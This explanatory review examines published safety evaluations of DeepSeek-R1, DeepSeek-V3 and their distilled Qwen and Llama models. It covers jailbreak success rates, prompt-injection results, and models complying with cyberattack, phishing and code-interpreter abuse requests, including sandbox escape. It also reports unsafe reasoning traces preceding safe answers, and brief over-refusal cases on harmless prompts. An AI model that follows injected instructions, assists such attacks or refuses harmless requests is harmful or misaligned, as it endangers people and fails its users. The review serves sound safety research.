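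### Is R1's safety "moderate"?

DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with GPT-4o is reasonable for direct questions. R1 gave about 282 unsafe answers and GPT-4o about 246, and the 95% intervals for their unsafe rates (23% to 28% and 20% to 25%) overlap. The comparison may be slightly unfair to R1, since GPT-4o's figure includes the effect of OpenAI's filters. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the judge for this test was given R1's reasoning traces. If it was, some of R1's responses may have counted as unsafe because of the trace alone, which couldn't happen with GPT-4o because it has no trace.

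DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour "exceptionally well" fits its hosted service but not the weights that people download. Without risk control, 28.9% of R1's answers to these questions were unsafe, the highest rate of any model DeepSeek tested. The rate was 22.5% for GPT-4o and 14.1% for Claude. With the hosted service's risk control on, R1's rate fell to 6.6%.

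Jailbreaks raised R1's unsafe rate by 60.7 points, compared with 8.4 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek had changed the judge's instructions for this test so that it would check more strictly for manipulation, which may explain part of each increase. It can't explain the difference between the models, because the same judge assessed them all. DeepSeek writes that all the models rejected more requests under jailbreaks, but its figures show that R1 without risk control rejected fewer.

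DeepSeek attributes the weakness of open models under jailbreaks to people running them locally without a risk control system. Filters probably account for some of the gap between R1 and GPT-4o, whose rejection rate rose from 17.1% to 57.3%. But DeepSeek also tested V3 without risk control, and its unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 36.4%, so the lack of a filter can't be the main reason R1's rate reached 85.9%.

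DeepSeek's results do support the word "superior" for the hosted service. With the risk control filter on, R1 gave unsafe responses to 4.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 12.1% for o1 and 26.2% for Claude. However, DeepSeek designed the filter, wrote the questions and chose the jailbreaks, so the filter may work better on this test than on someone else's.

### Song lyrics and the HarmBench score

Without risk control, R1 scored 35.0% on HarmBench, less than half of GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek says R1 did badly on questions about intellectual property, for example by failing to refuse a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". The result would be much less alarming if copyright explained most of the low score.

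*HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the set, lists 200 standard requests, 100 about copyright, 100 with extra context and 110 with images. Copyright requests therefore make up a quarter of the 400 text requests. Even if R1 failed all of them, those failures would account for only 25 of the 65 percentage points it lost.

DeepSeek probably didn't use all 400 HarmBench requests. Its table gives ten HarmBench scores, counting those with and without risk control, and every one ends in .0, .3 or .7, as scores from 300 requests always do. A test with 400 requests could not produce GPT-4o's 72.7%, since 290 safe responses would give 72.5% and 291 would give 72.75%, which rounds to 72.8%. DeepSeek may have combined the standard and copyright requests to get 300, which would make copyright a third of the test.

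This version is more favourable to DeepSeek's explanation but still does not fully explain R1's score. A score of 35.0% on 300 requests means 195 unsafe responses. If R1 failed all 100 copyright requests, it failed 95 of the other 200, or 47.5%. GPT-4o failed 27.3% of the whole test, including the copyright requests.

The reasoning trace accounts for another part of the low score. When DeepSeek hid R1's trace, the score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%, or 69 fewer unsafe responses out of 300. In those cases, R1 apparently wrote something unsafe in its trace but not in its final answer. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward was supposed to cover the trace too, so the training worked less well there than in the answers. Hiding the trace changed R1's scores on the other five public benchmarks by at most 1.1 points.

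Hiding the trace from users would therefore remove some of the risk, but R1's score of 58.0% with the trace hidden is still well below GPT-4o's 72.7%. Up to 100 of the 126 unsafe responses that remain could be song lyrics or other copyrighted text.

The results with risk control on give some reason to doubt that the number was so high. Only 32 responses were still unsafe with risk control on and the trace visible. None of V3's 11 standards mentions copyright, although lyrics might fall under the general rule about obeying local laws. If risk control doesn't screen for lyrics, R1 can't have failed many more than 32 copyright requests. DeepSeek could settle the question by publishing R1's HarmBench results for each category.

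On the other public benchmarks, which cover topics such as bias, scams and self-harm, R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5%. Most of the rival models also scored above 90%, so these benchmarks barely distinguish the models. DeepSeek reports an average of 95.0% for R1 with risk control and 85.9% without it. The two averages use identical scores for five of the six benchmarks, so the whole difference comes from HarmBench.

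### Later models and tests for severe risks

DeepSeek's safety documentation is sparse for some models and much more extensive for others, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026). In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, they examined the model cards (the pages on which developers describe their models) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About three-quarters had safety-specific fields, but the safety sections often warned only that a model might produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer had tested it. Chae and colleagues measured the amount of safety documentation by counting safety-related keywords, which shows how much a card mentions safety but not whether the developer ran good tests.

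DeepSeek has reportedly also tested its models for severe risks without publishing the results. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that the company completed an evaluation of risks to public safety and social stability. The evaluation's scope and date are unknown. Chang and Hsiao link the secrecy to the Chinese government's caution, which they say leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. An unpublished evaluation may help DeepSeek decide what to release, but people who run the model weights can't use it.

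DeepSeek has been more open about V4, commissioning a published evaluation from Concordia AI that tested the model with and without guardrails. Its new policy is to test models without the hosted service's safeguards before releasing their weights, and R1's jailbreak results show why such testing is valuable.

DeepSeek's disclosure has improved, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is still vulnerable to jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that an older, publicly known jailbreak worked on the model without changes. Someone with little skill could reuse the same text for many harmful requests.

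## DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3

Whether R1 is less safe than V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, depends on the test. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time and V3 36.4%. Outside testers found much smaller gaps under jailbreaks, and several found V3 easier to jailbreak. On requests without jailbreaks, R1 did worse than V3 on most test sets, but not on the largest.

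### Tests of policy violations, cyberattacks and jailbreaks

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's o3-mini and two models based on Llama on seven public test sets, using GPT-4o to judge the responses. Two of the eight authors worked at Cisco Research, and Cisco paid for part of the study, though it has no obvious stake in which DeepSeek model scores better.

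The table covers the six sets that measure unsafe behaviour. Zhou and colleagues report safety rates for the first four (on AIR-Bench, 51.6% for R1 and 38.8% for V3). The table converts these to unsafe rates, so a lower number is better throughout.

| Test | Prompts | R1 unsafe | V3 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (requests that break regulations or company policies) | 5,694 | 48.4% | 61.2% |
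| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 377 | 92.6% | 85.4% |
| Abuse of a code interpreter | 500 | 50.4% | 17.8% |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 810 | 73.9% | 84.6% |
| Prompt injection | 251 | 40.2% | 34.3% |

AIR-Bench is the broadest of the six tests, with 314 risk categories drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. R1 leads V3 on it without refusing everything that sounds risky. On 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which measures over-refusal, R1 fully or partly refused ten and V3 refused five. Some of R1's refusals were odd. When asked why purple carrots should not get visas to enter the United States, for example, it replied with a statement about China's commitment to equality.

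The cyberattack requests cover 377 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. R1 responded safely to 7.4% of the requests and V3 to 14.6%. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, but neither model would stop many attackers.

R1 did far worse than V3 in the code-interpreter test, where a user asks a model that can run code to misuse that ability. R1 complied with 59% of the requests involving social engineering (tricking people), and V3 with 6%. For post-exploitation (what an attacker does after breaking into a system), R1 complied with 70% and V3 with 10%. V3 did worse in only one of the five categories, escaping from the closed container the code runs in, where it complied with 46% and R1 with 36%.

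The prompt-injection gap is much weaker evidence. The attacks worked 101 times on R1 and 86 times on V3, a difference that could be due to chance. R1 was more vulnerable when the user typed the overriding instruction directly. When the instruction was inside other material the model had to read, the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time on both models.

R1's advantage over V3 on the WildGuard jailbreaks nearly disappears if unsafe reasoning traces count against it. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge R1's traces separately from its answers, and it found 81.1% of the traces unsafe on these prompts. In the more serious cases, R1 set out methods that would help an attacker in the trace, then refused in the answer. In others, the trace contained only general information that R1 was considering for a safe reply.

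### How much an unsafe answer helps

A vague hint and a detailed set of instructions count equally toward an unsafe rate, so Zhou and colleagues also measured how much an unsafe answer would help the person asking.

Zhou and colleagues took the AIR-Bench requests to which both R1 and V3 had responded unsafely and scored those responses with two reward models trained to rate helpfulness. R1's answers generally scored higher, and the researchers found that reasoning models' responses were usually more detailed and better structured. A reward model can give a high score to a long, tidy answer that contains mistakes, so this result doesn't establish that R1's instructions would work.

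In the phishing test, the model being evaluated played an attacker who tried, over several messages, to get a victim to reveal information or run malware. Another language model played the victim. R1 and V3 attacked in every conversation, so both had a safety rate of zero. Llama 3.3 then graded the attackers' skill from 0 to 5.

| Skill | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3.78 | 2.58 |
| Argumentation | 3.03 | 2.23 |
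| Rapport | 1.86 | 1.70 |
| Average | 2.89 | 2.17 |

A test that counted only refusals would not have shown this difference, which matters because when two models never refuse, the more persuasive one is the greater risk. The scores may not apply to human victims, since language models played the victim and did the grading.

### Results on a Chinese benchmark

R1 scored much worse than V3 on CNSafe, a benchmark that Ying and colleagues based on a Chinese security standard. They scored four of the standard's five categories. They left out the fifth, which covers whether a model is accurate and reliable enough for demanding uses such as medical information, because judging it takes expert knowledge.

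R1's attack success rate (ASR) on direct requests was 42.3% and V3's was 11.1%, averaged over the four categories and over Chinese and English. R1's rate was higher in every category, with the gap ranging from 23 points for discrimination to 37 for commercial misconduct. The gap was much wider in English than in Chinese.

Jailbreaks reversed the order, succeeding more often against V3 than against R1. Ying and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 cases in ten categories using three kinds of jailbreak: invented scenarios, openings that push the model to agree, and indirect instructions. Safety experts then refined the prompts. V3's attack success rate reached 95% to 100% in most categories, while R1's was typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. People checked every response, so the reversal is unlikely to be an artifact of the LLM judge.

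V3's refusals of plain requests were therefore easy to bypass, at least with these prompts. V3 appeared much more resistant to jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own test, which paired questions with jailbreak templates at random. Ying and colleagues' experts adjusted their prompts, which may explain much of the difference.

### Results on HarmBench and later versions

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning traces, includes a test of R1 and V3 on 200 HarmBench requests. Llama-Guard, a model that flags unsafe text, classified 30.0% of R1's responses and 18.0% of V3's as harmful. None of the requests concerned copyright, so song lyrics can't have affected the result as they did in DeepSeek's own HarmBench test.

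Those rates correspond to 60 harmful responses from R1 and 36 from V3. Half of the difference comes from one category, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful responses to 46.4% of requests and V3 to 3.6%. The percentages imply 28 requests, with 13 harmful responses from R1 and one from V3. On the other 172 requests, the rates were 27% for R1 and 20% for V3, a gap that chance could explain. The finding is alarming for that one category but is much weaker evidence about R1 in general.

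The researchers then had R1 write jailbreaks for the same requests. The jailbreaks raised the share of harmful responses to 72.5% for R1 and 66.0% for V3. Google's small model Gemma 2 9B, which had given a harmful response to just one plain request in 200, reached a similar 73.0%.

Two other comparisons favour R1. In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), 35 attack probes succeeded 34.9% of the time against R1 and 39.1% against its non-reasoning version. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compares later releases of the pair, R1-0528 and V3-0324, using scores where lower is safer. On 120 plain requests, the two models scored almost the same (30.0% and 30.8%). On 96 jailbreak prompts, R1-0528 scored 39.6% and V3-0324 66.7%, a difference too large to be due to chance even with so few prompts.

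### Three explanations

Zhou and colleagues suggest that R1 received too little safety training, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* offers the same explanation. DeepSeek did add the safety reward late and use it only briefly. But if that were the only cause, R1 should have done worse than V3 on every test, and it did better on AIR-Bench and on several sets of jailbreaks. The results would make more sense if R1's safety training had covered forbidden topics well but tasks involving code poorly. No published study has tested this.

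Ying and colleagues attribute R1's higher ASR to its visible reasoning trace, which they think attackers can exploit. An attacker could read a trace and adjust the next prompt, but CNSafe's requests were fixed in advance, so nobody did that in this test. The trace could have raised R1's ASR here only if the judges counted unsafe material in it or if writing it changed the answer. R1's lower ASR under jailbreaks also counts against the explanation, because the trace was just as visible there.

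In the code-interpreter test, GPT-4o judged 49.6% of R1's final answers safe, against 82.2% of V3's. These figures exclude the traces, so unsafe material in the traces can't explain the gap either. When the traces were judged alone, R1's safety rate was 38.9%.

The trace may still affect whether R1 refuses a request. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 usually refused when it reasoned about safety in its trace and concluded that the request was unsafe. Under jailbreaks, they saw this fail in three ways. Sometimes R1 identified the danger but carried on with the request, sometimes it accepted the jailbreak's cover story, and sometimes it didn't reason about safety at all. The trace can therefore lead R1 to refuse a request that V3 would have answered, or to comply with one that V3 would have refused at once. This could explain why R1 does better than V3 on some tests and worse on others.

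The third possible explanation is R1's greater capability. This is the most natural explanation for its phishing scores and more detailed answers, and it may also have widened the gaps in unsafe rates. In the cyberattack and code-interpreter tests, Zhou and colleagues counted a response as safe if it contained nothing that helped with the request, so a model that tried to help and failed could be rated safe.

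Capability doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe, however. OpenAI's o3-mini also reasons before answering, and it gave safe responses to 80.9% of the cyberattack requests and 95.4% of the code-interpreter requests. Zhou and colleagues caution that they could not see all of o3-mini's safety mechanisms, so filters outside the model may account for some of the safe responses.

### Why the pair is not a clean experiment

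Because DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 separately from their shared base, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace.

Models built from the same base can differ in safety depending on their later training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared two branches of OLMo 3, an open model family with published versions from each stage of training. Both branches start from the same base, but one is trained to reason (Think) and the other to answer directly (Instruct). On AILuminate, a public set of harmful requests, the finished Think model gave unsafe answers 15.3% of the time and the finished Instruct model 9.8%.

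Latif and colleagues decline to attribute the difference between the two finished models to reasoning, because ordinary changes in training shifted the rate by about as much. The rate for the Instruct branch alone rose from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end of its training.

### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

A better test uses a hybrid model, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 is the usual choice. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that turning reasoning off places an empty trace at the start of the model's reply, and that Qwen3 has learned to answer directly after it.

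Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 this way, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size:

| Qwen3 size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the largest model fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers also counted unsafe traces, the increases grew to between 5.2 and 13.4 points and were clear at all four sizes.

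*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) extends the result to larger models, using 2,000 harmful queries from the WildJailbreak set. With reasoning on, the rate of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for Qwen3-8B, from 32.3% to 35.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for Qwen3-32B. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) also reports that almost all the models it covers were easier to jailbreak in thinking mode.

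Results for Qwen3 differ between tests. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest and largest models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer, with more refusals and less usable harmful content.

Reasoning can appear to make a model much less safe when a study counts unsafe traces as well as unsafe answers. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested ten models with reasoning on and off. They published detailed SORRY-Bench figures for four of them, three Qwen3 models and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. When a response counted as unsafe if either the trace or the answer was unsafe, the average unsafe rate was 9.3% with reasoning off and 16.3% with it on. When only final answers counted, the rate with reasoning on was 10.8%. Most of the seven-point increase therefore came from responses in which only the trace was unsafe.

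The average also hides differences between models. All three Qwen3 models gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on, while GLM-4.5-Air's rate of unsafe answers fell from 14.9% to 9.1%. Li and colleagues similarly found that reasoning made GLM-4.5-Air, ByteDance's Seed-OSS and OpenAI's gpt-oss models more resistant to jailbreaks, but made Qwen3 more vulnerable. Reasoning also helped most models recover when an attacker had written the beginning of their response.

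Even this method doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasoning. Developers train the two modes on different examples, and the safety examples may not be equally good in both. Some reasoning may also remain when it is switched off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per mathematics problem with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Tests that compare the modes could therefore underestimate the effect of reasoning.

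The most relevant hybrid model for DeepSeek is V3.1, which the *FlagEval Findings Report* covers along with three other hybrids. The table shows V3.1's scores for harmful responses, where lower is safer.

| Model | Plain requests, off | Plain requests, on | Jailbreaks, off | Jailbreaks, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 12.5% | 30.0% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
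| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |

Reasoning did not make V3.1 less safe in either test. Its improvement under jailbreaks was nine prompts out of 96, which could be chance. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe on plain requests but much safer against jailbreaks.

These results make it unlikely that reasoning alone caused R1's largest deficits. The largest increase for plain requests in the table is 17.5 points, for Qwen3-235B-A22B, and most of the other Qwen3 increases are under 10. R1 trailed V3 by 31 points on CNSafe and by 33 in the code-interpreter test. Differences in training probably explain much of both gaps, and unsafe traces may also have contributed to the CNSafe gap.

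The evidence that reasoning makes models less safe is stronger for agents. *Risky-Bench* (2026) compares four models, including the later DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with thinking on and off. Thinking made all four more vulnerable to attacks planted in a codebase or in tool feedback. Its effect on attacks through user instructions or the agent's memory varied, making some models less vulnerable and others more so.

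## The distilled Qwen and Llama models

Of DeepSeek's six distilled models, only the one built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct started from a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Distillation weakened the effects of that safety training on some tests but not all. The share of safe responses to requests to misuse a code interpreter fell from 70.4% to 43.2%, but the distilled model resisted jailbreaks better than the original. The other five started from base models, so comparing them with safety-trained models from the same family doesn't show how distillation affected their safety.

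### The parent of each student

DeepSeek names the parent models in its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the telecoms company China Unicom, gives a different list, in which the parent of every distilled model is an "Instruct" version.

| Student | Parent according to DeepSeek | Parent according to Zhang and colleagues |
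|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

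DeepSeek's list of base models is more likely to be right, since DeepSeek made the distilled models. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the same six base models, and Yamaguchi and colleagues agree with DeepSeek on the base models of the two distilled models they studied.

The difference matters because a distilled model can only lose refusals that the model it started from had. If R1-Distill-Qwen-14B refuses less often than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the reason may be that it never had the Instruct model's safety training. The comparison still helps someone deciding which of the two to download. The 70-billion-parameter Llama pair provides the clearest evidence of the effect of distillation itself.

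### Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and its student

Zhou and colleagues included this pair in their comparison of R1 with V3, using the same prompts and judge. The table shows the share of safe responses, so higher is better.

| Test | Prompts | Parent | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Abuse of a code interpreter | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% |
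| Phishing conversations | 200 | 4.0% | 0% |

The code-interpreter result is the most serious, with 136 fewer safe responses out of 500. The cyberattack gap is 18 requests and could be due to chance. The AIR-Bench gap is too large to be due to chance, but its direction varies by category. The parent was more than 20 points safer in some categories, including security risks, while the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

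In Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak test, the attack success rate (ASR) on the WildGuard prompts fell from 82.1% for the parent to 74.6% for the student, or about 61 fewer successes out of 810. This contradicts their conclusion that distillation compromised safety "consistently in all the safety tests". However, GPT-4o judged 84.7% of the student's reasoning traces unsafe, so an attacker who can read the trace gains at least as much from the student as from the parent.

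Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern, with attacks succeeding 63 times out of 251 on the parent and 98 times on the student. All of the increase came from attacks in which the user typed the overriding instructions directly, which succeeded 31 times on the parent and 66 times on the student. When the instructions were inside other material, each model followed them in 32 of 55 cases.

The student fully or partly refused 13 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 8 for its parent, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, the student replied that it had no access to internal company information.

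Jiang and colleagues compared the same two models using 350 pairs of responses to harmful requests and jailbreaks, all from cases that a safety classifier had flagged. They asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was safer, and it rated the parent's response safer in 45.7% of pairs and the student's in 32.3%. Because only flagged cases were included, these figures don't measure how often either model is unsafe overall, but they are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the parent was safer.

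The researchers also compared the student with Llama-3.1-70B, the base model from which Meta made the parent. The student won 76.6% of the time, so it seems to have kept a good deal of Meta's safety training.

### All six students in Chinese

Zhang and colleagues tested the distilled models and the six Instruct models on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark that covers the same five areas of risk as CNSafe. The first part has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content. The second has risky questions that a model should refuse, ideally while offering constructive guidance. The published percentages imply that the first part has 1,567 questions and the second has 463.

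Each cell in the table gives the Instruct model's result first and the student's second. Only the last row compares a student with its actual parent.

| Size | Multiple-choice accuracy | Risky questions refused | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
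| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report that safety declined overall after distillation. They base this mainly on multiple-choice accuracy, which fell for four of the six distilled models, most of all for Qwen 14B. But multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model will help with something harmful. A model can recognise a risky passage and still write one, and it can choose the wrong option because its Chinese is weak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distilled Llama 8B improved because DeepSeek's training examples taught it more Chinese.

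The risky questions test behaviour more directly, and the distilled models did better on them. Four gave fewer harmful responses than their Instruct versions. The exceptions were the distilled Qwen 14B and 32B, which gave six and four harmful responses, while their Instruct versions gave none.

In the Llama 70B pair, harmful responses fell from 32 to 16, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from questions about violating Chinese social and political values, where harmful responses fell from 27 to 12. The examples reused from V3 may include refusals of such questions, which would explain the change, but outsiders can't check this because DeepSeek has not published the examples.

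The distilled models declined most on discrimination. In the multiple-choice part, all six scored lower on it than the Instruct models, by 25.4 points for Qwen 7B but only 2.0 for Llama 8B, a difference that could be due to chance. They also refused fewer of the risky questions about discrimination. The largest declines within this area reached 44 points, on health discrimination, for the two smallest distilled Qwen models.

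After distillation, Llama 70B answered 76 fewer multiple-choice questions correctly, and questions about discrimination account for 66 of those. Because this is the only comparison of the same model before and after distillation, distillation probably harmed the model's handling of discrimination. Zhang and colleagues later retrained the distilled models to make them safer.

### Safety by size

Jiang and colleagues tested R1 and all six distilled models on 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. They chose Llama-Guard to classify the responses after comparing four automatic methods with human labels on 272 responses. It matched the human labels 88.2% of the time, the highest rate of the four. The table gives the share of responses it classified as safe, at a temperature of 0.

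| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 7B student | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| Llama 8B student | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 14B student | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 32B student | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B student | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 62.8% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety improves with size. This is broadly true of the four distilled Qwen models, although the two smallest were built on models specialised in mathematics. The effect of size is less clear for the largest models. The distilled Llama 70B was built on an Instruct model and R1 was trained with its own safety reward, so either could be safer than the smaller models for reasons other than size. On the jailbreaks, R1 scored slightly below the distilled Llama 70B, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

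Testing only one response per request can overstate how safe a distilled model is when someone asks repeatedly. In another run, Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 60 StrongREJECT requests. On average, 60.0% of the distilled Llama 70B model's responses were safe, but all five were safe for only 33.3% of the requests, compared with 78.3% for R1.

These results look much worse than those of Murphy and colleagues, who found that the 70B student refused nearly every plain request. One reason is that Jiang and colleagues assessed the reasoning trace together with the answer. When they assessed the two separately, 22.4% of the StrongREJECT responses from R1 and its students had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. Murphy and colleagues also used a different scorer. The lower estimate of risk is more relevant to a company that hides the trace from its users.

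### The aiXamine scores

A newer comparison suggests a large loss of safety in the Llama 8B student. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 models and grouped the results into nine scores out of 100. The "safety alignment" score averages results on nine sets of harmful or sensitive prompts. The model listed as Llama3.1-8B scored 96.6 on it, the Llama 8B student 73.4 and the Qwen 14B student 83.0.

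The 8B student also resisted fewer jailbreaks, and its score fell from 55.4 to 43.9. Its score for answering harmless requests fell only from 90.3 to 89.2, so a general reluctance to refuse does not explain the weaker resistance.

Deniz and colleagues treat Llama3.1-8B as the student's starting point, but a base model without assistant training would be very unlikely to score 96.6 for safety, so they probably tested the Instruct version. If so, the 23-point gap has the same problem as most of the China Unicom comparisons, and it can't show that distillation removed the refusals that the distilled model lacks.

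The study's most striking result is a fall in "adversarial robustness" from 56.9 to 2.6 between the same two models. This score measures whether a model can still classify short texts correctly, for example as positive or negative, after someone has subtly changed the wording. It does not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Even as a measure of classification, 2.6 is suspiciously low. Most of the tasks have two possible answers and the rest have three, so guessing would score about 47. The model is probably failing to give usable answers. Deniz and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut the model off before it finished reasoning. They attribute the score instead to the distillation method, which they say makes a model overconfident and sensitive to small changes. But another model distilled from R1, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 in the same test,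 so neither the token limit nor distillation from R1 is enough to explain the low score by itself.

### How distillation weakens refusal

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make the training examples more likely. It does nothing to preserve behaviour that the examples leave out. If almost every example answers the request in full, the model can drift towards answering every request, even though nobody intended to remove its refusals.

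About 75% of the 804,745 examples DeepSeek used to train the distilled models are mathematics or code. These examples also have the longest responses, so they make up about 92% of the training tokens. The "general" category, where refusals are most likely to appear, makes up about 6% of the tokens. DeepSeek's filter for correct answers would have discarded any refusals among the reasoning problems.

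DeepSeek trained each student on the whole set two or three times in batches of 64, or roughly 25,000 to 38,000 updates to the weights. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was lowest for the Llama 70B student and five times as high for the smallest Qwen student. The effect seen in the Llama pair may therefore be smaller than the effect the same process would have on a smaller Instruct model.

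Zhou and colleagues offer this kind of accidental damage as a hypothesis. They cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when users don't intend it. A proper test would distil the same Instruct model twice, once with DeepSeek's examples alone and once with refusals added, and compare the results.

Forgetting can't be the whole story, because it doesn't explain why the Llama 70B student resisted jailbreaks better than its parent. Imitation of R1 might. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the student's results were often closer to its teacher's than to its parent's:

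| Test | Parent | Student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, ASR | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Directly typed prompt injections, ASR | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7% |
| Code-interpreter abuse, safe responses | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |

The cyberattack requests are an exception. R1 responded safely to only 7.4% of them, but the student's rate of 22.3% was much closer to its parent's 27.1%. Still, the table suggests that distillation passes on some of the teacher's behaviors, both good and bad, as well as weakening the parent's.

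### The first sentence of the trace

Imitation of R1 would also explain why distilled models built on base models refuse any requests at all. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied two of these, the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B models, and found signs that their refusals came from R1.

They first looked for the point in a trace at which the Llama student settles on refusing or complying. They took 32 prompts for which the outcome depended strongly on the trace, cut the traces off after each sentence, and had the model complete each fragment ten times. The outcome was often fixed after the first sentence, whereas in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it took shape more gradually. Because the prompts were chosen for how much the trace mattered, the result may not hold for requests that a model nearly always refuses or answers.

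Small differences in the first sentence of the trace could change whether the model refused or complied. For one request about financial crime, the researchers started the trace with different opening sentences and sampled 15 completions from each. The Llama student refused every time when the opening described someone else asking the question, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.00, but complied when the opening treated the question as a problem to figure out, with a score of 0.98.

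The same two sentences scored 0.13 and 1.00 in the Qwen student, although the two students have base models from different companies. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students learned the association from R1. The students differed more on another opening, which scored 0.18 in the Llama student and 0.58 in the Qwen student.

The opening that led to compliance resembles DeepSeek's mathematics examples. The sample trace in DeepSeek's paper also begins with a line about trying to solve the problem. After training on hundreds of thousands of such examples, a distilled model might start on a harmful request as it would a mathematics problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test where this behavior came from.

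The trace could weaken an Instruct parent's refusals in another way. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that safety training in ordinary chat models mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A distilled model starts with its trace instead, so the parent's safety training may have less influence on those first words.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues fits this idea. They forced R1 and its distilled models to answer after an empty trace, and safety improved more than with a short trace or an extra-long one. However, some of that improvement would have happened even if the answers hadn't changed, because an empty trace can't contain anything unsafe.

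## Chinese and English prompts

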